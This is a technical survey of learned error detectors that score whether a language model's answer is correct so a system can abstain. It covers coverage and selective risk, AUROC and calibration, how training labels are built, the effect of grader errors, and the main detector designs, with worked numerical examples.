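# Learned error detectors: predicting whether a model's output is correct, and abstaining when it probably is not

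## What a learned error detector is and how its quality is measured

A learned error detector is a trained model that estimates the probability that another model's output is correct. Language models write wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, so a reader often cannot tell them apart. The detector learns from the model's past outputs, each labeled right or wrong. It then scores each new output, and the surrounding system shows or withholds the output based on that score. Researchers have built such detectors for trivia questions, mathematics problems, database queries and machine translation.

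### Generator, detector and release rule

The generator is the model that writes the answers. The detector takes the question and the generator's answer and returns a score, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. A release rule then compares the score with a fixed threshold.

Suppose a user asks who the third president of the United States was, and the generator answers "James Monroe". The detector gives this answer a score of 0.35. Because the score is below the system's threshold of 0.65, the system abstains, which means it withholds the answer and either returns "I don't know" or passes the question to a person or another system. If the generator had answered "Thomas Jefferson" and the detector had scored that at 0.92, the user would have seen the answer. The detector can stop a wrong answer but cannot correct it. It can also fail by scoring Monroe at 0.8,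 which lets an error through, or by scoring Jefferson at 0.5, which withholds a correct answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They used an unchanged copy of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, as the generator. Their detector is the same model with a small set of additional trained weights. It receives the question and the proposed answer but, unlike a grader, not the reference answer. They used the reference answers only to produce the labels for training and testing.

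Each sampled output gets its own correctness label, 1 or 0, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution and can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This is called sample-level accuracy, and the average of the labels for one question is the generator's success rate on it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question with a positive label and 10 with a negative one.

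What a detector can learn from those 30 labels depends on its input. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor that received only the question, and so estimated P(correct | question). All 30 copies are identical as inputs, so the best available prediction is the success rate, two thirds. A detector that also receives the answer estimates P(correct | question, answer), and can aim to score "Jefferson" near 1 and "Monroe" near 0. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. In a counterexample that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 picks integers at random and is right about 75% of the time.

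### Coverage and selective risk

If a model gives 100 answers and 60 are correct, the base rate is 60%, and a system that releases every answer is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose a detector releases only 50 of the answers, and 45 of those are correct. Coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, is then 50%. Selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, is 5 out of 50, or 10%.

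The withheld half contains 35 errors and 15 correct answers, so the detector caught 35 of the 40 errors but also withheld a quarter of the correct answers. Withholding 50 answers at random would have left the expected risk at 40%. The base rate also limits what any detector can achieve. Releasing 80 of these 100 answers means releasing at least 20 errors, a risk of at least 25%, because only 60 are correct.

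Selective risk is easy to confuse with the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer, which here is 5%. Either is a legitimate target, but guaranteeing one is different from guaranteeing the other.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, so either number alone can mislead. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The fair test is to compare the models' risk at the same coverage.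 Plotting risk at every coverage level gives the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve as one number, where lower is better.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The 60 correct and 40 incorrect answers above form 2,400 pairs. In 1,575 of them, the detector released the correct answer and withheld the incorrect one, and in 75 it did the reverse. In the other 750, both answers were released or both were withheld, so which one scored higher is unknown. A single pair of coverage and risk figures therefore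 only loosely constrains the AUROC, which could lie anywhere between 0.66 and 0.97 in this example.

Accuracy, the share of outputs that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of a detector when most outputs are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on answers by Gemma3-27B, which is correct on 78.8% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. One untrained score classified 78.9% of the answers correctly, about what a detector would get by calling every answer correct. A trained detector was only 0.7 points more accurate, at 79.6%, but its AUROC was much higher, at 0.811 compared with 0.707 for the untrained score.

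Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A detector is calibrated if, of the outputs it scores at 0.8, 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the departures: sort the outputs into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between score and label:

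Brier = (1/N) Σ (scoreᵢ − labelᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a detector that always predicts 0.5 gets 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, so a better score alone is not enough to tell which of the two improved.

A detector can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model with a score of 0.9 on every correct response and 0.8 on every incorrect one. The invented example below compares two detectors on five answers.

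| | Label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Answer 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Answer 5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE, one bin | | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Detector A scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, but its average score is 0.90 when only 60% of the answers are correct. Detector B is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but it is useless for choosing among answers. A threshold of 0.89 on detector A would release three answers, all correct. But an operator who took A's scores at face value might set the threshold at 0.8, expecting at most a fifth of the released answers to be wrong. That threshold would release all five answers, including the two incorrect ones.

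Choosing which answers to release therefore requires only a good ranking and some labeled data to set the threshold. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability. But uneven miscalibration also damages the ranking, as Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) point out in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. If scores are inflated on unfamiliar questions but accurate on familiar ones, then when the two kinds of question are mixed, wrong answers to unfamiliar questions rank above right answers to familiar ones.

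### Confidence signals that require no training

A developer can also get a score without a learned detector. The method that takes the least compute uses the generator's own token probabilities (a token is a word or piece of a word). One common version averages the logarithm of the probability that the generator assigned to each token of its answer. A weakness of this score is that it measures how likely a particular wording is. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the generator's probability is split between them.

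Still, a model's probabilities do carry information about whether its answers are correct. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, where wording hardly matters, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the score. The probabilities were consistently too high, but AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the weakest model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest. AUROC rose with the models' accuracy on the questions (a correlation of 0.83), whereas calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy. Because the models are old and the format is favorable, this difference between AUROC and calibration matters more than the exact values. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before any chat training. The one chat-trained version they examined looked badly miscalibrated until they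 flattened its probabilities with a single adjustment.

Another option is to ask a model whether an answer is correct. In the method known as P(True), the model receives a question and a proposed answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True" as opposed to "False". Terven and colleagues used P(True) as the baseline for a trained detector. On 1,784 trivia answers, the original score had an AUROC of 0.779 and a Brier score of 0.314. Rescaling it with a fitted logistic curve cut the Brier score to 0.189 but left the AUROC unchanged, because a rising curve preserves the order of the scores. Fitting the curve on the detector's 8,000 training labels did no better. Training the detector on those same labels, with the full text of the question and answer as input, raised the AUROC to 0.852. The labels therefore helped only when the detector could use them to learn new features of the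 question and answer.

Xiao and colleagues got a different result on MMLU answers by Llama3.1-8B, where most of the visible gain from a trained detector was in calibration. P(True) already ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.807, but its calibration error was 0.219. The trained detector had an AUROC of 0.857 and a calibration error of 0.017.

Agreement among repeated samples is a stronger alternative to a learned detector. Semantic entropy, in the version Zhang and colleagues used, draws ten extra answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers of "Jefferson" give an entropy of 0. Seven of "Jefferson", two of "Monroe" and one of "Adams" give about 0.80, which indicates doubt. The method misses mistakes that the generator repeats in every sample, because matching answers give low entropy. It also gives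 one score per question, so it cannot rank different answers to that question. Zhang and colleagues still found that it performed about as well as a learned probe, a simple classifier trained on the generator's hidden states (the vectors of internal values it computes while processing text). When the same share of questions was answered under both methods, the average risk over nine combinations of model and dataset was 31.3% with semantic entropy and 31.5% with the probe. The probe's advantage was that, once trained on labelled data, it adds almost no computation per answer, whereas semantic entropy requires ten more generations.

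A second model can also supply a score without labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes running the first model's answer through another model and measuring how improbable the answer's tokens are, on average, under that second model. A high average is a warning that the answer may be wrong. The score can be used like a learned detector's, but the method isn't trained on past successes and failures.

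A different approach is to train the generator itself to say "I don't know". TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that Zhang and colleagues examined, rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and an error with −1. There is then no separate score and no threshold to adjust, so each trained model has one coverage level. Changing the reward for abstaining usually had little effect on coverage, which varied by less than five percentage points across three versions of the reward in eight of nine settings. Unlike a detector, such training also changes the answers themselves, so a lower error rate may come from better answering rather than better abstaining.

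### Origins and names

The idea of abstaining to improve accuracy is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs in pattern recognition and the resulting relation between errors and rejections. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the rule as predicting the most probable class only when its probability is high enough, and rejecting the input otherwise. Chow's analysis assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

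El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and asked what a system can achieve when it must learn from a finite sample. They adopted the term "selective classification" and framed the subject as a trade-off between risk and coverage. They showed that even without noise, when a perfect linear classifier exists, a learner that must never err has to reject every input under some data distributions. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the framework to deep image classifiers and gave a method for choosing a threshold that keeps risk below a chosen level with high probability. They used the network's own highest output probability as the score and did not train a separate error detector.

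Detectors for generated text developed partly independently. In *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, Quirk (2004) trained a predictor of translation quality on human-annotated output, and question-answering systems such as IBM's Watson had components that checked proposed answers. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues combined the two lines of work, using a small classifier to predict whether a question-answering model is right and a threshold to decide whether to answer. Verifiers for language models' solutions to school mathematics problems followed in 2021.

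Papers use different names for a learned error detector. Kamath and colleagues call theirs a "calibrator", a word that elsewhere means only the curve that rescales a score. Terven and colleagues write "selector", and Zhang and colleagues "confidence estimator". In mathematics the usual word is "verifier", as in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026). *HSRM* (2026) uses both "verifier" and "hidden-state reward model". Xiao and colleagues prefer "correctness model", which they define broadly enough to include prompting a model without training it. They note that a version without access to the answer is also called an "assessor". "Judge" needs the most care because it can mean a detector, but in many of these papers it means a language model that holds the reference answer and produces the correctness labels.

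## Turning past outputs into training data

A detector learns from a table whose columns are a question, an answer the generator gave, and a correctness label. Xiao and colleagues call such a table a correctness dataset. Answers are easy to collect because the generator can answer the same question any number of times. Labels need an outside source of truth, and labeling mistakes affect both the detector and any measurement of how well it works.

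### From questions to labeled answers

The developer starts with questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will receive in use. They should be hard enough that the generator gets a fair share wrong. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a generator's hidden states, whether it was about to answer correctly. They chose datasets on which their models had middling accuracy, to get enough right and wrong answers to learn from, and avoided multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are common. The developer also has to remove questions that appear in the test set. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) started with 3,105 trivia questions and dropped 105 that matched a test question. A match meant the same ID, the same normalized text, a shared run of 13 words, or a word overlap of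 at least half.

The generator then answers each question with the same settings it will have when deployed. Sampling several answers per question helps because they often include both right and wrong ones. A detector trained on both has to learn something about the answers, not only which questions are hard.

Grading labels each answer 0 or 1, but some outputs are neither right nor wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* collected 3,000 replies from the open-weight model OLMo 3 and excluded 432 that hit the length limit and 28 that were abstentions, which left 2,540. *CHORD* (2026) uses a judge model to sort replies into correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions, then labels both correct answers and abstentions 1. This labeling suits a detector of false statements, but it would inflate the base rate of correct answers in a system that chooses which answers to release, because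 every "I don't know" would count as correct.

When the developer splits the data into training and test sets, all answers to one question must go into the same set. Otherwise the detector can memorize during training that "Jefferson" is the right answer to a question, and get credit at test time for recognizing it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared a grouped split with an ordinary random one for probes that detect corrupted reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.996 with grouping and 0.995 without it, so shared problems had not inflated the result. The same rule applies outside language. In *PRISM*, Swarup and Hiremath (2026) predicted the outcomes of cricket matches from the state of play after each over. They kept all observations from a match together and tested on later seasons than they trained on.

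Some developers also balance the classes, by dropping correct answers or repeating incorrect ones. If 95% of the training answers are correct, a detector can get a low training loss while learning little about errors. But balancing changes what the scores mean. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time and the training set is half right and half wrong. An answer whose features are equally common among right and wrong answers will score 0.5, although its real chance of being right is 0.9. If the detector is calibrated on the balanced set, the correction is to multiply the odds by the real ratio of right to wrong answers, which here is 9:

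p / (1 − p) = 9 × score / (1 − score)

A score of 0.8 then becomes a probability of 0.97. The correction does not change the ranking of outputs, but a threshold chosen on balanced data would give the wrong risk in deployment.

The developer therefore sets aside another group of questions, with the natural mix of right and wrong answers, to rescale the scores and choose the threshold. A small group gives only a rough estimate of the error rate among released answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* held out 264 labeled answers for validation. If a system released half of a set that size and 10% of the released answers were wrong, the standard error on that 10% would be 2.6 percentage points.

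### Cobbe and colleagues' verifier

The best-known early example for language models is the work of Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. They built their verifier as follows:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems and their human-written solutions.
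2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and label each one correct if its final answer matches the reference.
3. Train a second model for one pass over these solutions to predict the labels.

The second model started as a copy of the generator, with a small added output for the score. Cobbe and colleagues kept the two models separate so they could stop training the generator early. After the first few passes through the training data, the generator's solutions became less varied, and the share of test problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts began to fall.

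Cobbe and colleagues used the verifier to choose among answers, not to abstain. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that gave a single answer. Verification did not help when there were few training problems, which they attributed to the verifier memorizing the right final answers before it learned general signs of correct reasoning. Sampling more solutions to the same few problems might not fix that.

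They also compared two kinds of verifier. A solution-level verifier gives one score after reading the whole solution. A token-level verifier gives a score after every token, and is trained to predict the finished solution's label each time. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, while the solution-level verifier soon overfitted. With dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one. Much of the token-level verifier's advantage therefore seems to have come from overfitting less.

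Other comparisons were less expected. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large one. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics rather than check the solution thoroughly. Training the verifier to keep predicting the text of solutions, alongside the labels, also improved it.

Later work kept the same basic method. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model, because the label depends only on the outcome. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* samples 16 solutions per problem, where Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100, and reserves 2.5% of the problems for validation. It trains with cross-entropy instead of squared error, a choice that Cobbe and colleagues found made a negligible difference in 2021. Some datasets now label parts of a solution as well as the whole. *How Reliable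 are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used GPT-5-nano to grade each chunk of reasoning, which cost about $746 in total across its models and datasets. Other datasets, such as the one from Xiao and colleagues, pool answers from several generators.

### Questions the generator has already seen

Cobbe and colleagues sampled solutions to the same problems they had used to fine-tune the generator. This is risky because a generator is right more often on questions it was trained on than on new ones, which leaves the detector fewer errors to learn from. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme case, in which an image classifier was 95.56% accurate on its training images and 65.96% accurate on held-out ones. That is about 44 errors per 1,000 training images, compared with about 340 per 1,000 held-out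 images.

A detector trained on such outputs sees too few errors and learns too high a base rate of correct answers. It can also learn that high confidence means an answer is right, because the generator may be very confident on questions it has memorized. On a new question, the same confidence is weaker evidence. Cobbe and colleagues trained their generator for only two passes, so many of the solutions they sampled were still wrong, which limited the problem but did not remove it.

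The simplest fix is to collect outputs on questions that the generator has never been trained on. *MetaErr* (2026) does this for image classifiers, training its error predictor on a held-out "probe set". But the generator can't train on the held-out questions, and a small held-out set from an accurate generator contains few errors. When Corbière and colleagues trained their detector on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the training set, its area under the precision–recall curve for errors (higher is better) fell on five of six combinations of model and dataset. For one network on handwritten digits, which the classifiers got right more than 97% of the time, it fell from 57.3% to 33.4%. It rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%, on the dataset with the 30-point accuracy gap. Holding out data is therefore most useful when the generator overfits badly and still makes many mistakes on new questions.

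With out-of-fold outputs, the developer doesn't have to give up any data. *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization* (2026) describes the general procedure. With 10,000 questions and five folds, the developer trains a generator on 8,000 questions, has it answer the other 2,000, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. This produces answers to all 10,000 questions, each from a model that was not trained on that question. Charniak and Johnson (2005) used this kind of scheme, taken from earlier work by Michael Collins, in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*. Their generator proposed up to 50 grammatical analyses of each sentence, and a second model learned to pick the best.

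This method requires five training runs, which is practical for a small model or a small set of added weights. The detector learns from five generators that were each trained on a fifth less data than the final one, so their errors may differ a little from the final generator's. Developers would not pretrain a large language model five times to get training data for a detector, so they instead use questions they believe are new to the model, such as ones written after its training data was collected.

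### What each way of grading gets wrong

Exact matching compares the answer with a reference, usually after removing differences in case and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right ones that are worded differently, as Terven and colleagues found in a human check of their own labels. Mathematics checkers that recognize some equivalent expressions have the same weakness. *TinyV* (2025) used two language models to recheck 226,000 responses that a widely used checker appeared to have rejected. Both models judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. The most common causes of these rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that such rules accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Small settings also affect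 the results; in one audit they cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the answer extractor, the checker's version and the filtering rule with any claim about correctness.

Matching the final answer also accepts solutions that are right by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that finds x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but gets full marks because the question asks for |x|. In another solution, confused working ends abruptly in the correct answer, x = 1003. These labels are accurate if users need only the answer, but they still train the detector to accept reasoning that will fail on other problems. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution of this kind that received a low score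 from their verifier. The score was wrong according to the final-answer label, though arguably right about the reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) includes a set of such cases to test whether a checker examines the derivation as well as the result.

Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs, tend to accept wrong programs because they cover only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of samples that a stricter set of tests failed. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the stricter tests also rejected correct programs. The number of tests passed is more informative than a single pass or fail. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) ran candidate programs on 16 generated tests. By the benchmark's own tests, 4.2% of programs were correct in the group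 that passed the fewest generated tests and 86.8% in the group that passed the most, so labeling everything in the top group "correct" would still mislabel 13.2% of its programs.

For free-form text, many researchers use a judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers from three small models, 499 as factually correct and 401 as not. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to check, in effect, whether the reference supported everything in the answer, it marked 381 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations, often because they added true details that the short reference lacked. When it was prompted to object only to contradictions and false claims, it wrongly rejected only 76 correct answers,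 but the number of wrong answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. The change affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, reducing the number of correct answers it rejected from 84 to 54.

Word-overlap scores did worse than a well-instructed judge. One of them, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Published detector evaluations often count an answer as correct when this score is above 0.3 or 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues found the best agreement with their human labels at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, and even then ROUGE-L missed 197 of the 401 wrong answers.

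Other checks of judges have been more favorable. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on 1,853 answers supplied with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The two agreed on 95.3% of them. The judge rejected 8.5% of the correct answers and accepted 0.46% of the incorrect ones. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) used the unanimous vote of three judge prompts, and a blind human check agreed with 98 of 100 labels. But judges can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite one with a false-positive rate of 33.6% on mathematics problems.

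Human labels are the usual standard for these comparisons, but people also disagree with each other. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of their answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 between the two people. For GPT-5.4 with the better prompt, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 across the three generators. The reference answers can be wrong too. In one sample that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of the questions to be turned into database queries had annotation errors.

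A bad enough grader can make good detectors look useless. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four untrained detectors on two small models. AUROC was 0.69 to 0.89 on trivia questions, but 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where answers were graded by word overlap. That grader put the models' accuracy at about 60%, while published figures for models of that size are below 30%. Mittal and Mittal attribute the low AUROC entirely to the grader, but the detectors may also be partly responsible. Three of the four measure disagreement among repeated samples, so they may miss a common misconception that a model repeats every time. The trivia results also rest on only 5 to 12 correct answers per model.

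### How 5% wrong labels change the measured risk

Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, so that the true selective risk is 10%. If the grader marks 5% of the right answers wrong, 45 good answers join the 100 errors, and the measured risk is 14.5%. If it instead marks 5% of the wrong answers right, 5 errors disappear, and the measured risk is 9.5%. With both kinds of mistake it is 14%. In general, where r is the true risk, a is the share of right answers marked wrong and b is the share of wrong answers marked right:

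measured risk = (1 − r)a + r(1 − b)

| True risk | 5% of right answers marked wrong | 5% of wrong answers marked right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 0.95% | 5.9% |

The first kind of mistake matters more as the detector improves, because it affects right answers, and nearly all the answers a good detector releases are right. A system with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of about 6%, and no threshold could bring the measured risk below 5%. Mistakes of the second kind are smaller in this table but more dangerous, because they make a system look safer than it is.

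If a and b are known, the formula can be reversed:

r = (measured risk − a) / (1 − a − b)

A developer has to estimate a and b from a sample that people have checked. Suppose people check 100 right answers and find that the grader marked 5 of them wrong. The 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the measured risk is 14% and b is fixed at 5%, the true risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

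Purely random label errors harm training less than they harm measurement. A detector that fits the noisy labels perfectly learns b + (1 − a − b)p instead of the true probability p. When both error rates are 5%, its scores range from 0.05 to 0.95 instead of 0 to 1, but their order stays the same. Gupta and Joshi give the same formula for noisy rewards in reinforcement learning.

Real grading errors are rarely random. If a string match rejects "George Washington, the first US president", it will probably reject other long answers too, and the detector can learn to give long answers low scores. If the same string match produces the test labels, those low scores will count as correct. Sampling more answers does not average the mistakes out, because the grader tends to repeat them on the same question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight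 answers to the same problem. Tests of how well detectors handle noisy labels should therefore include realistic mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) corrupts 15% of its training labels in several ways, including random flips and errors copied from real disagreements among annotators.

### A label for each answer or a rate for each question

The developer can train the detector to predict either the 0/1 label of each answer or the generator's success rate on the question. If the correct answer is "Jefferson" and the generator gives it seven times in ten and "Monroe" three times, a success-rate target would teach the detector to give both answers 0.7. That score can help the developer decide whether to send the question to a stronger model before generating any answer, but it can't help in choosing between the two answers.

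A detector that sees only the question learns to predict the success rate whether it is trained on single 0/1 labels or on the rate itself, so using the rate only makes the labels less noisy. Estimating the rate accurately also requires sampling many answers per question. For a question with a true success rate of two thirds, an estimate from 4 answers has a standard error of 0.24, and one from 30 answers still has a standard error of 0.09. Xiao and colleagues trained on single 0/1 labels partly to avoid this repeated sampling. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the generator's most probable next token, so each question had one answer. Their labels show whether the generator is right under that setting, not how often it would be right if it sampled.

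At the first token of a solution, a token-level verifier has almost nothing to distinguish one attempt from another, so its best prediction is close to the success rate for the problem. Later in the solution, its best prediction is the chance of finishing correctly from that point, and at the end it is the chance that the completed solution is correct. The training labels are only 0 or 1, but averaging them over many attempts gives these probabilities.

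Corbière and colleagues used a graded target for single outputs, training their detector to predict the probability that the classifier had given to the true class. This target distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. On two image datasets, it beat a 0/1 target by 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points on their measure of error detection. They suspected that it helps most when errors are scarce, because correct predictions also carry information with a graded target. The method does not transfer directly to free-form answers, which have no fixed list of classes.

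### How many labels a detector needs

A simple probe may need few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the average hidden state before right answers with the average before wrong ones, and scored new questions by where their hidden states fell along the line between the two. On trivia, 160 labeled questions were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540. Probes for larger generators needed fewer labels. But more labels did not help when the signal was missing. The probe trained on trivia stayed near chance on GSM8K at every training set size.

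The most systematic evidence comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, who trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. They defined probe error as 1 − AUROC, so that chance is 0.5 and perfection is 0. With a million labels, error in telling true statements from false ones fell steadily with the size of the model, from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one of 72 billion. They fitted this limit as E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22), where N is the number of parameters in billions. With D labels, the error was approximately

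E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

with B = 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 models. The last fraction is the part of the possible improvement that the probe has not yet achieved. It starts at 1 with no labels and shrinks faster for larger models. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its limit, and the largest only 240.

For a model of about 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of roughly 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. A 72-billion-parameter model reaches about 0.82 with 1,000 labels. These figures are rough, since the formula's predictions differed from the measured errors by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. B also has to be fitted for each family of models. It was 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 models, so they need about an eighth as many labels for the same progress.

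Wu and Wei's probes classified prepared statements and requests, not answers sampled from the model being probed. Their examples also came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, such as "United States Army" and "United States Marine Corps". The pairing removes easy clues, such as an obscure topic, that help a detector on ordinary questions. This may partly explain why their label counts are higher than those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

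The number of labels also affects which probe to use. Wu and Wei compared a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token with a larger one that reads every layer at every token. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the linear probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger one was better with more.

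## Detector designs and how each is trained

The same set of questions, answers and correctness labels can train different kinds of detectors. The simplest is a probe, which takes the generator's hidden states as input. A developer can also fine-tune a language model to classify answers as true or false, give a language model a scalar head, which outputs a number, or train a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

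| | Probe | True/False model | Scalar head | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hidden states the generator has already computed | Text of the question and answer | Text of the question and answer | Text of the question and answer |
| Output | One probability | One probability | A probability at the end or at every token | A written critique and a verdict |
| Trained weights | A few thousand | Usually a small adapter with millions of weights | The head, plus an adapter or the whole model | Usually the whole model |
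| Extra work per answer | One dot product | One pass over the text | One pass over the text | Often thousands of generated tokens |
| Typical failure | Learns which questions are hard and little about the answers | Loses calibration during fine-tuning | Early scores reflect only the question's difficulty | Accepts a plausible but flawed argument |

### The training loss and its minimum

Probes, True/False models and scalar heads usually learn by minimizing binary cross-entropy. Over N labeled outputs, this is

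loss = −(1/N) Σ [labelᵢ log scoreᵢ + (1 − labelᵢ) log(1 − scoreᵢ)]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 either way.

The score that minimizes this loss is the true probability of correctness given the detector's input. To see why, take all the outputs that look identical to the detector, and let p be the share of them that are correct. The detector has to give them all the same score s, so its average loss on them is

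ℓ(s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

and the derivative is

ℓ′(s) = −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / [s(1 − s)]

For s between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the loss falls as s increases to p and rises beyond it, with its minimum at s = p. The same holds for every group of identical inputs, so the detector with the lowest total loss assigns each input its own value of p. Squared error, which Cobbe and colleagues used for their verifier, also has its minimum at s = p, because the derivative of p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² with respect to s is 2(s − p). Statisticians call losses with this property proper.

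This guarantee applies only to the probability given the detector's input, so a detector with an uninformative input minimizes its loss by giving every answer the base rate. It also assumes that the detector can represent the true probabilities, an assumption that *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) makes explicit in its proof. Training has to find the minimum, with enough data that the proportions of correct answers in the training set match the real ones. The labels have to be right, and the outputs in use have to come from the same distribution as the training outputs.

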